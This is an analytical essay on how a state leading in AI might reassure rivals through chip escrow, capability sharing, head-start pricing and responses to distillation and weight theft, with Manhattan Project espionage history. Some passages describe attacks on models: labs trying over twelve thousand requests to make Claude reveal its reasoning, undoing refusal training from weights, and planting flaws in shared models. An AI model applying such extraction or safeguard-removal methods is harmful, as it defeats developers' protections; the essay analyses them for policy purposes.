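In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable as a deposit and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise, so the penalty does not depend on voters or allies punishing the leader. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

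If the host had to return a deposit of money on a fixed date, a hostile leader could wait to get it back and attack the next day. A deposit of chips avoids this problem because the leader can keep using the chips while they are abroad, so they can stay there indefinitely. Patell and Guest also consider having a deposit returned some time after the leader reaches a set level of AI capability, which would give the recipient time to catch up or negotiate.

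But the deposit must still be worth at least V to a hostile leader, and a deposit that large may be politically impossible. Its value may also fall as the leader grows richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time or choosing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A leader strong enough to dominate the recipient might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to do so before the host could destroy it. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

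### Taking domination off the table

The leader could also try to make domination impossible, a step Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI systems that can't design new superweapons, or that refuse to help with such work even when the government asks. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. If the recipient were certain the guarantee would hold, it would no longer need to know the leader's type.

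Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its refusal training. The recipient would also have to know that the leader had no secret system without the restriction. Even a system that refused to design weapons might help with general scientific research that led to them, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider making each generation of AI pass the restriction on to the next, but warn that this could make dangerous systems harder to correct and let someone lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

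### What sharing would change

Patell and Guest set aside policies that preserve a balance of AI capabilities, and they do not analyse sharing. They ask how a state could show restraint after gaining a decisive advantage, whereas a balance would prevent it from gaining one. They admit that this distinction is partly a matter of definition. Their game extends naturally to a capability transfer, but the extension that follows is not in their paper.

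In their game V is fixed, so the leader has to find a penalty large enough to match it. But a transfer can reduce V. A recipient with a model nearly as good as the leader's can repair the networks the leader might attack and work on defences against new weapons. If V falls from 10 to 2, the penalty needed to restrain a hostile leader also falls from 10 to 2, and a modest deposit of chips might be enough.

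The recipient still wouldn't learn whether the leader is benign or hostile. Suppose sharing makes either type less secure, lowering its payoff by 1, and the recipient will attack if the leader doesn't share. A benign leader shares because war would lower its payoff by 3. A hostile leader avoids the same war and also keeps a prize worth 2, so it shares too. Kydd's range of stakes was meant to expose a hostile state. A large transfer can instead reassure the recipient by changing what the leader could do, whatever its intentions.

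Sharing capability helps with the type shift problem, because a new government inherits the smaller lead. It may also reduce what the recipient would lose if dominated. If that loss falls from 30 to 6, the recipient will wait unless it thinks domination is more than 50 per cent likely.

The recipient may not need full equality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over today's systems but not over systems only slightly behind it. If so, a transfer that keeps the recipient one step behind could remove most of V. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable mutual pause possible under a wider range of conditions. Their preprint does not model sharing or preventive war.

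A leader that limits its own power might reveal something about its aims. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, study a rising state that chooses how far to shift power in its favour and a declining state that can respond with anything from minor harassment to war. When limited responses are available, the rising state can credibly show its preferences by holding back. Similarly, Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, finds that limited containment reduces a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals. In Patell and Guest's game, the recipient can only attack or do nothing, which may make honest signals look rarer than they would be between real governments.

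### What the leader may have kept

A transfer reassures the recipient only if V stays low until the leader could dominate the recipient. Suppose the leader shares everything today, and that on some measure its capability then doubles every six months while the recipient's doubles every year. By that measure, the leader will be twice as capable as the recipient after one year and eight times as capable after three. A recipient that expects this will see the transfer as only delaying the leader's dominance. To keep V low, the leader would have to share again, slow down, or help the recipient improve faster, for instance by passing on training methods as well as finished models.

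The leader may also have a better model that it hasn't disclosed. V might then still be 10 when the recipient thinks it is 2, and a penalty of 2 would not restrain the leader. Suppose the recipient sees a 30 per cent chance that a hidden model exists and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would use it to dominate. The chance of domination is then 15 per cent, and 15 per cent of 30 is an expected loss of 4.5, which is more than the recipient would lose in a war. The recipient would attack even if the leader had described the shared model accurately.

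Sharing a model does not give the rival the weapons the leader has already designed with it. Patell and Guest expect the United States to keep such weapons in its most secret defence programmes, which even Congress may learn very little about. An early transfer would therefore reduce V more than the same transfer after years of secret weapons work.

Some effects of sharing work against reassurance. A hostile leader that has helped its rival has more reason to fear that the rival will overtake it. If it would lose 4 by leaving its remaining advantage unused, the penalty needed to restrain it rises from 2 to 6. The recipient might also become better at fighting a preventive war. If the transfer cuts the recipient's loss from war from 3 to 1 but its loss from being dominated only from 30 to 20, it will attack when the chance of domination reaches 5 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Defensive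 help is therefore safer than help that is equally useful for attack, even before counting the added risk of accidents and misuse.

### If the recipient doubts that domination is possible

In the game, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would be less sure, since they may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. Adversaries may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the leader has to reassure them only until they catch up.

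If the recipient thinks each of the three has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of domination is their product, 12.5 per cent. The recipient's expected loss from waiting is then 3.75, so it still prefers war, where it expects to lose 3. But a signal that lowers the last chance from 50 to 30 per cent reduces the expected loss to 2.25, so the recipient waits. In this milder case, even a weak signal can prevent a war without proving that the leader is benign.

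Whether the milder case applies depends partly on whether the leader can gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions for such an advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very rapidly, because other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that the leader no longer feared retaliation.

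*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. That could expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which work as a deterrent because they are hard to find. Navies could not adapt quickly, because the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines takes more than a decade to build, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, which might make a disarming strike realistic for the leading country.

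The sceptics point out that a disarming first strike would have to be almost perfect. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, gives the example of a strike that destroys 95 per cent of 600 warheads. The remaining 30 could still do damage that few leaders would accept. AI might also help the defender. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and make missiles harder to find. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to give a decisive advantage.

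The sceptics have the better case for the near future, because a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time and the leader can't rehearse it against the real target. Their case is weaker for the 2030s if AI speeds up research as much as its developers expect. But the risk of preventive war depends on what the recipient's government believes, and a government that fears for its survival may attack while scholars still disagree.

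Those beliefs also affect what a leader should share. If the recipient is worried about its missile submarines, help in detecting and defeating new sensors would reduce V far more than a general-purpose model would. If it doubts that domination is possible, a dramatic offer might alarm it. Patell and Guest warn that new limits on AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way. An offer to share frontier AI to prevent domination could likewise make the recipient believe that the leader thinks domination is within reach.

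## Pricing an offer of capability that will soon leak

A transfer narrows the leader's advantage only for as long as the recipient would otherwise have gone without. If the leader hands over a model in January, and the recipient would have built or downloaded an equally good one in May, the leader gives up four months as the only holder. The money it spent on training doesn't count as a cost of sharing, because that money is gone either way. A hostile leader can make the same calculation, so it may offer a gift that looks generous while giving up very little.

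### The price of a head start

Three quantities determine what the leader gives up:

- v is what a month as the only holder is worth to the leader.
- L is the exclusivity period, the number of months for which the leader alone would hold the capability if it did not share and nobody stole or copied it early.
- h is the monthly rate at which theft or fast copying ends that period early.

If h is zero, sharing costs vL. Otherwise the later months count for less, because the leader may no longer be the only holder by then. The chance that it still is after s months is e^(−hs), and adding up the value of every month until L gives

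cost = v(1 − e^(−hL))/h.

If the exclusivity period is four months and h is 0.25, the leader has a 22 per cent chance of losing exclusivity in any one month and a 63 per cent chance of losing it within four. By sharing, the leader gives up about 2.5v, compared with 4v if nothing could leak.

Kydd's range of convincing offers depends on α, the size of the first step relative to the later, decisive one. If the decisive stake is worth 12v, the same as a year of exclusive use, then α is 2.5/12, or about 0.21. Both the 12v and the 0.25 are invented, so it helps to see how α changes with other values.

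| Exclusivity period | α if nothing leaks (h = 0) | α if h = 0.05 | α if h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 7 months | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

When h is 0.25, tripling the exclusivity period raises α by only about half. The cost cannot exceed v/h, which is 4v here, so α stays below 0.33 no matter how long the leader's technical advantage would have lasted.

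### How long a lead lasts

The best public evidence on L comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once one of them matches the leader's model, any rival with enough chips has the capability. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this delay using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three from 2023 to October 2025. It was six months when they required the open model to score strictly higher.

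A recipient that fears cyberattack will care more about cyber skills than about a general index. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

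These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because developers tune their models for the public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is. If the true lag is eight months, α is 0.29 when h is 0.25, and α is 0.67 if nothing leaks.

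The lag also varies by task and over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trail by about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a different general index, GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index to GLM-5.2's 51, and nobody yet knew how long an open model would take to reach 60.

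A leader offering its newest model is usually in that position, because a lag can be measured only after others have matched a model. After a large jump, the wait can be much longer. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in cyber skill that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Early evidence suggests that they will need time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

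The two governments may also disagree about L because the recipient knows its own unreleased models. Suppose its laboratories are one month from matching the gift, but the leader expects them to need four. Although the recipient gains only a month, it should still treat the offer as a sacrifice of 2.5v when it judges the leader's aims, because that is what the leader thought it was giving up. However, a hostile leader with good spies might know that the laboratories are only a month away, and would then be giving up only 0.9v.

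### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can use distillation to shorten the exclusivity period without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of covertly doing it to American models on an enormous scale.

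Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its investigators matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

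By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Many of the campaigns sought the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer. One laboratory tried over twelve thousand different requests to find which made Claude reveal its reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

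Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and favours export controls on chips, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a committee of Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Microsoft researchers made similar observations as early as 2024, according to Just Security. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

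*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The technique is ordinary, and some of the evidence for this comes from China's own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Such documents support the claim that distillation is widespread, but they do not show that Anthropic's counts are correct.

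Nobody has settled how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish article that draws on The Economist, puts Chinese models three to six months behind and suggests that the gap could be almost twice as long without distillation. The number of exchanges a company collected can't settle the question, because it is a poor measure of how much the company's models improved.

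The lead may also lengthen again. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic estimates that its defences have cut the harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent but warns that the effect may not last, Realtid reports.

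The four-month lag already reflects any contribution from distillation, so h should cover only losses that come sooner than that, to avoid counting distillation twice. If the leader's laboratories guard their weights fairly well and h is 0.05, then α at four months is 0.30. In the formula, the leader also loses exclusivity all at once. In practice a lead wears away unevenly, because distillation copies some skills and misses others.

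### An empty gesture or a sensible first step

If trust is one in three, the separating range starts at an α of 0.67, so a gift of 0.21 is far too small. But if trust is one in ten, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.25, which includes the same gift.

The smaller gift is enough at low trust because a hostile leader expects to find few partners it can deceive. With the decisive stake at 12v, posing as benign is worth 8v to it on average at t = 1/3, so it will give up 2.5v to do so. At t = 0.1, posing is worth only 2.4v, so it won't give up 2.5v. A benign leader at that level of trust will risk up to 3v.

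Critics who consider sharing a leaky capability an empty gesture can point to the first case. The recipient would have had the model by summer anyway, and a hostile leader who knew this could make the same offer, so it shows little about intent. The second case helps those who favour small early steps. Two states that deeply distrust each other can't begin with a large concession, since no sensible benign government would make one, and a few months' head start is about as much as they can exchange.

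Which of them is right depends partly on whether the recipient gives anything in return. Kydd's range is based on the assumption that it does. The flaw-finding model in the earlier example was a one-sided gift. A hostile leader held back because sharing it would have meant losing 7 to gain 5 in trust. If early leaks cut that loss to a third, the leader would lose only about 2.3 to gain 5, and so would share the model.

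The case for small steps therefore holds only for an exchange between very distrustful states, and even then only for a narrow range of exclusivity periods. With t at 0.1 and h at 0.25, the period has to be between about 3.7 and 5.5 months. Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag, four and six months, give an α of 0.21 and 0.26. A four-month lag would make the offer convincing, but a six-month lag would make it too dangerous for a benign leader to send. A leader could hardly use these estimates to make sure an offer falls within the range, though it might do so by luck.

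### Better models held in reserve

The recipient also has to ask whether the model on offer is the leader's best. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic has openly withheld Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, from the general public.

Suppose that every benign leader makes the offer, while a hostile leader makes it only if it has a better model hidden and so loses little by sharing, and that 30 per cent of hostile leaders have such a model. If the recipient's trust starts at 10 per cent, then out of 100 possible leaders, 10 are benign and share, and 27 of the 90 hostile ones also share. The offer raises the recipient's trust to 10 in 37, or 27 per cent. With Kydd's payoffs, the recipient needs 50 per cent before it will cooperate. If its trust had started at one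 in three, the same offer would have raised it to 63 per cent.

For trust to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, at most one in nine hostile leaders could have a hidden model. If trust starts at one third, up to half of them could. Suspicion of hidden models therefore weakens the signal most between deeply distrustful states, where a small gift otherwise looked most promising. The leader could name its unreleased models and let the recipient compare them with the gift, but it would still have to show that it had no others.

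### Publishing the weights for everyone

A leader that tries to reassure all its rivals at once by letting anyone download its model gives up its exclusive hold as surely as it would in a private handover. But the signal to any one rival is weak, because publication also brings rewards that have nothing to do with that rival's trust, such as customers and influence over what other developers build. If publishing the flaw-finding model brings a hostile leader 3 in business and prestige on top of the 5 in trust, it gains 8, loses 7, and so publishes.

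Publication also increases the expected loss from sharing for benign and hostile leaders alike, because criminals who download the model can attack either leader's hospitals just as easily. AISI describes the risk of misuse from open release as persistent and irreversible. This risk adds nothing to the extra loss that deters a hostile leader from sharing, so a cautious benign leader may hold back while a reckless hostile one goes ahead.

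The models developers publish are also often not their best. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, then launched GPT-5 two days later without releasing its weights. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. A rival government comparing the two would learn more from the model whose weights OpenAI withheld.

### Raising the price

The simplest way for a leader to give up more is to share sooner. If it waits until only one month of a four-month lead remains, it gives up 0.9v and α falls to 0.07. It could instead share three months before its own public release, while outsiders cannot query the model and so cannot distil it. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models. With h at 0.05 before release and 0.25 for the four months after, the leader gives up about 5v, and α is 0.41.

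Sharing training know-how can cost even more, because it outlasts any one model and distillation captures it poorly. Realtid reports that American companies now put more than half of their computing power into reinforcement learning (in which a model finds solutions by trial and error) and related methods, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. Distillation can copy some of the results of this training, but it doesn't teach a developer how to run the process. The Shanghai researchers themselves cautioned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If a method would have stayed exclusive for a year, with h at 0.05 and the same monthly value, sharing it costs 9v. This gives an α of 0.75, which is enough to separate the types at a trust of one in three.

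Help with deployment matters when the recipient can't use the shared model immediately. Suppose its engineers need two months to adapt a flaw-finding model to their own networks, and their own equivalent would have been ready for use in four months. A hostile leader can exploit the unrepaired flaws for the first two months, so it gives up only about 1v by sharing just the weights. If it also sends people who can get the model working on the first day, it gives up the full 2.5v.

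Better security at home also makes a later gift of capability a greater sacrifice, because the leader would otherwise have kept the capability to itself for longer. For a leader with a seven-month lead, cutting h from 0.25 to 0.05 raises α from 0.28 to 0.49. Security alone does not reassure a rival, since a hostile leader wants it too.

Putting more at risk is useful only where the two states already have some trust. At t = 0.1 a benign leader will risk no more than 3v, so it would refuse to hand over the training method that works at one in three. The most distrustful pairs of states are left with finished models and short head starts, which are also what a hostile leader with something better in reserve can most easily give up.

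## Why stolen weights reveal nothing about the victim's intentions

A rival can also get a finished model by having its spies copy the weights from the leader's servers. The stolen copy is identical to one the leader could have given it, but it is not evidence about the leader's aims, as a gift would have been, because the leader never chose to share it.

### A gift and a theft of the same model

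Take a recipient whose trust in the leader starts at 0.3. It thinks that 60 per cent of benign leaders would share a certain model, but only 20 per cent of hostile ones. Out of 100 possible leaders, 30 are benign and 18 of those share. The other 70 are hostile and 14 of those share. A recipient that receives the model is therefore dealing with one of 32 leaders, 18 of them benign, so its trust should rise to 18/32, or 0.56. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

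(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56.

If thieves manage to steal the model from 40 per cent of leaders of either type, they rob 12 of the 30 benign leaders and 28 of the 70 hostile ones. Benign leaders make up 30 per cent of the victims, the same share as among all leaders, so the theft doesn't change the recipient's trust. A success rate of 5 or 95 per cent would give the same result, as long as it is the same for both types.

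When an employee leaks the weights, the choice is the employee's own. The rival state may learn a good deal from it about that person's politics or debts, but nothing about what the government intends.

### What a theft does change

Stealing a model's weights shifts the balance of capability as much as receiving the same files as a gift, so theft can also reduce what a hostile leading state would gain by domination. The state that stole the weights then has less reason to start a preventive war, although it trusts the leading state no more than before. The effect may be smaller than with a gift, because no engineers come with stolen files to get the model working, and a leading state that discovers the theft may hurry to build something better.

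The victim can learn something about the thief, because the thief chose to steal. If a theft lowers a benign leader's trust in its rival from one in three to one in five, the largest first step the leader will risk in Kydd's game falls from 2 to 0.67, and it may drop an offer it was ready to make. But the leader should not read too much into the theft, because a benign state frightened of a rival far ahead of it also has a strong reason to steal.

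A theft also affects how much the recipient can learn from a later offer of the same model, depending on whether the leader knows about the theft. A leader that knows the recipient already has the weights gives up almost nothing by offering them. If 90 per cent of both benign and hostile leaders would then make the offer, the recipient's trust stays at 0.3. A leader that hasn't noticed the theft still believes it is making a sacrifice, so its offer should raise trust to 0.56, even though the recipient gains nothing from the files. Often the recipient can't tell whether the leader knows. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, then 75 per cent of benign leaders and 55 per cent of hostile ones would make the offer, and trust rises only to 0.37.

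### Careless guards, revealing files and claims of consent

Thieves might not succeed equally often against benign and hostile leaders. A hostile leader loses more when its rival gets the model, so it may guard the weights more closely. If thieves succeed against 50 per cent of benign leaders and 40 per cent of hostile ones, a successful theft raises the recipient's trust only from 0.3 to 0.35. The effect could also go the other way. A benign leader that worries about terrorists getting the model might have better security than a hostile one, and Brundage counts good security among the things a benign developer should be able to show. If the two rates are swapped, a successful theft lowers trust to 0.26.

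Other files on the same servers may tell the thief much more than the weights do. Imagine that the thieves come home with a plan for shutting down the recipient's power grid. Armed forces draw up plans for wars that they don't want, so perhaps 20 per cent of benign leaders would have such a file, against 60 per cent of hostile ones. Trust then falls from 0.3 to about 0.13. The plan is informative because its writers did not expect the recipient to read it. A leader that expects burglars can leave reassuring memos for them to find, and these deserve no more belief than a reassuring speech. (It can plant flaws in the model as well.)

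A leader might also claim afterwards to have allowed the theft, but the recipient couldn't tell whether the security lapse was deliberate. A government whose voters would never accept a gift to a rival could leave the weights poorly protected on purpose, but a hostile leader would be just as glad to take credit for a loss they couldn't reverse. A letter of consent left with a third country before the theft would be better evidence, but the leader could leave one for every model they own and reveal only the one that matched the stolen model. In any case, a leader willing to consent in writing could have sent the weights.

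### What Moscow knew when Truman spoke to Stalin

Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from two countries that were then Soviet allies. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and that an informant in the British civil service told Moscow within days.

By July 1945 the Soviet security service knew a great deal about the American atomic bomb. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security to L.P. Beria* (1945) reproduces a report addressed to Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project later that year. It describes the bomb's plutonium core and the layers around it, and puts American stocks of uranium-235 at 25 kilograms in April, growing by about 7.5 kilograms a month. The report wrongly gave 10 July as the date of the first test,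 which took place on 16 July, and its estimate of the explosive power was a third of the true figure or less. A Soviet planner could still have used it to estimate how fast the American arsenal would grow, but it contained nothing about what Washington meant to do with that arsenal after the war.

To judge American intentions, Moscow had to look at what American leaders chose to do, and they had chosen secrecy. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes two wartime understandings between Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. In 1943 they agreed that neither country would tell a third party about the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to prepare for an agreement on its control. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's closest adviser on the bomb, came to suspect that the president wanted Britain and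 America to keep the bomb to themselves and use it to police the peace.

In June 1945 a committee of senior officials and advisers recommended that Harry Truman, the new president, tell the Soviets about the bomb. It added that he might propose later talks on making it "an aid to peace". On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman strolled over to Joseph Stalin and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He said nothing about talks. James Byrnes, his secretary of state, later recalled that the whole exchange took no more than a minute. (Byrnes remembered an American interpreter at Truman's side, whereas the Department of Energy has Truman going over without one.)

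Espionage let Stalin judge how candid Truman was being. The Department of Energy states as fact that Stalin already knew about the bomb, while the editors of the Soviet letter think it quite possible that Beria briefed him before he left for Potsdam. If he did know, he could compare Truman's one vague sentence with what his spies had reported about the bomb's design and the stocks of material, and see how much his ally was holding back. The theft itself revealed nothing about American aims, but it exposed Truman's choice to say so little.

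Truman's reticence was still weak evidence of hostility. Byrnes said that a fuller account might have brought the Soviet Union into the war against Japan sooner, which he wanted to avoid. That motive was hardly friendly, but it concerned the war in the Pacific and was not a plan to dominate the Soviet Union. If 60 per cent of benign leaders and 90 per cent of hostile ones would have said as little as Truman did, a listener who began with trust of 0.3 should have lowered it to 0.22.

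It is harder to establish how Moscow interpreted the secrecy. Bush had warned in 1944 that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own bomb, and eventually lead to a catastrophic conflict. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet programme employed only about twenty physicists during the war and sped up quickly in 1945, especially after news of the American test. That fits Bush's forecast, but it also fits the simpler explanation that any great power would have hurried once it knew the bomb worked, regardless of how its ally had delivered the news. Stalin revealed little in his own response, saying that he was glad to hear of the weapon and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

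Stalin would have learned far more about American intentions from one memorandum than he did from the blueprints. At Potsdam, Secretary of War Stimson gave Truman *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he advised going slowly on any disclosure. He wanted to explore how America's head start could help bring free speech and an end to secret-police rule to the Soviet Union. According to Stimson's diary, Truman said he had read the memorandum and agreed with it. A spy who copied it would have given Stalin direct evidence that Washington meant to use the bomb as leverage over the Soviet system.

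The thefts continued after Potsdam. In September the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on American production rates and ideas for better bombs, and a month later Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for Soviet scientists to copy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the American one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to need twenty years, while Bush and his colleague James Conant had expected three or four.

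The victims were slow to discover the thefts. Fuchs confessed only in early 1950, after decrypted cables exposed him, as Sarah Pruitt recounts for History.com. Historians identified another spy at the bomb project, Oscar Seborer, some seventy years after he passed on design information, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). American officials in 1945 therefore believed that they still had most of their secrets to give away. Moscow could have learned something about American intentions from an offer to share them, such as the one Stimson proposed that September, even where it already had the drawings.

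### Proof and accusation in the AI cases

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer there, of stealing more than two thousand pages, most of them in 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes pages on Google's specialised chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but does not mention model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

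The jury also convicted Ding of economic espionage, which requires proof that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of such evidence and let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The court has therefore found that Ding stole from Google, but not that he meant to help Beijing. The judge later sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. The government is appealing against the ruling on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

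The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is at a much earlier stage. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden behind a conference-room television. The company told the FBI, fired him and said it had no sign that he had taken weights or source code (Associated Press, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). In October, National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that the criminal complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed him. In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer and frequent contacts with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He has pleaded not guilty to eavesdropping and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI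 engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). By 25 November he was free on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

No court has tested the distillation accusations against six Chinese companies either. The same is true of the American agencies' suggestion, reported in IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing* (2026), that the Chinese government may have known.

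Ding's files describe how to build a supercomputer, and a reader in Beijing would learn nothing from them about whether Washington is benign. Recordings of executives are different because people in meetings talk about what they plan to do, and the bugged room was used to discuss OpenAI's dealings with government agencies. If the prosecutors are right, a foreign government that got such recordings could learn something about American aims even though no one in America had tried to signal them.

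### What the victim does next

Once a leader discovers a theft, it has a choice again, and its response can be a signal. If 60 per cent of benign leaders and 80 per cent of hostile ones would retaliate, retaliation lowers the thief's trust from 0.3 to 0.24, while a calm response raises it to 0.46. Calm shifts trust more here because hostile leaders are only half as likely as benign ones to stay calm. But a calm response is hard to recognise. A leader may be quiet because it hasn't noticed the theft, or because it has a better model and doesn't mind.

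In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's Shanghai company, Zhisuan, and four firms connected with MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that it accused of financing Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

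Beijing should learn little about American aims from the penalties on five firms. Almost any government would punish a theft that a jury had confirmed, if only to discourage others, and these penalties are narrow. Cutting off all Chinese access to American chips over the theft of the same two thousand pages would have been harder to explain as deterrence.

A leader whose model has been stolen could reveal more about its intentions by warning the thief of a dangerous fault than by holding back. Suppose the leader learns that the stolen model lets outsiders take control of any network it runs on. A hostile leader would have more reason than a benign one to keep quiet and use the fault. A warning that the thief could confirm with its own tests would therefore be evidence of benign intent, although, like the list of repaired flaws, it might be incomplete.

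## Checking a rival's model for hidden backdoors

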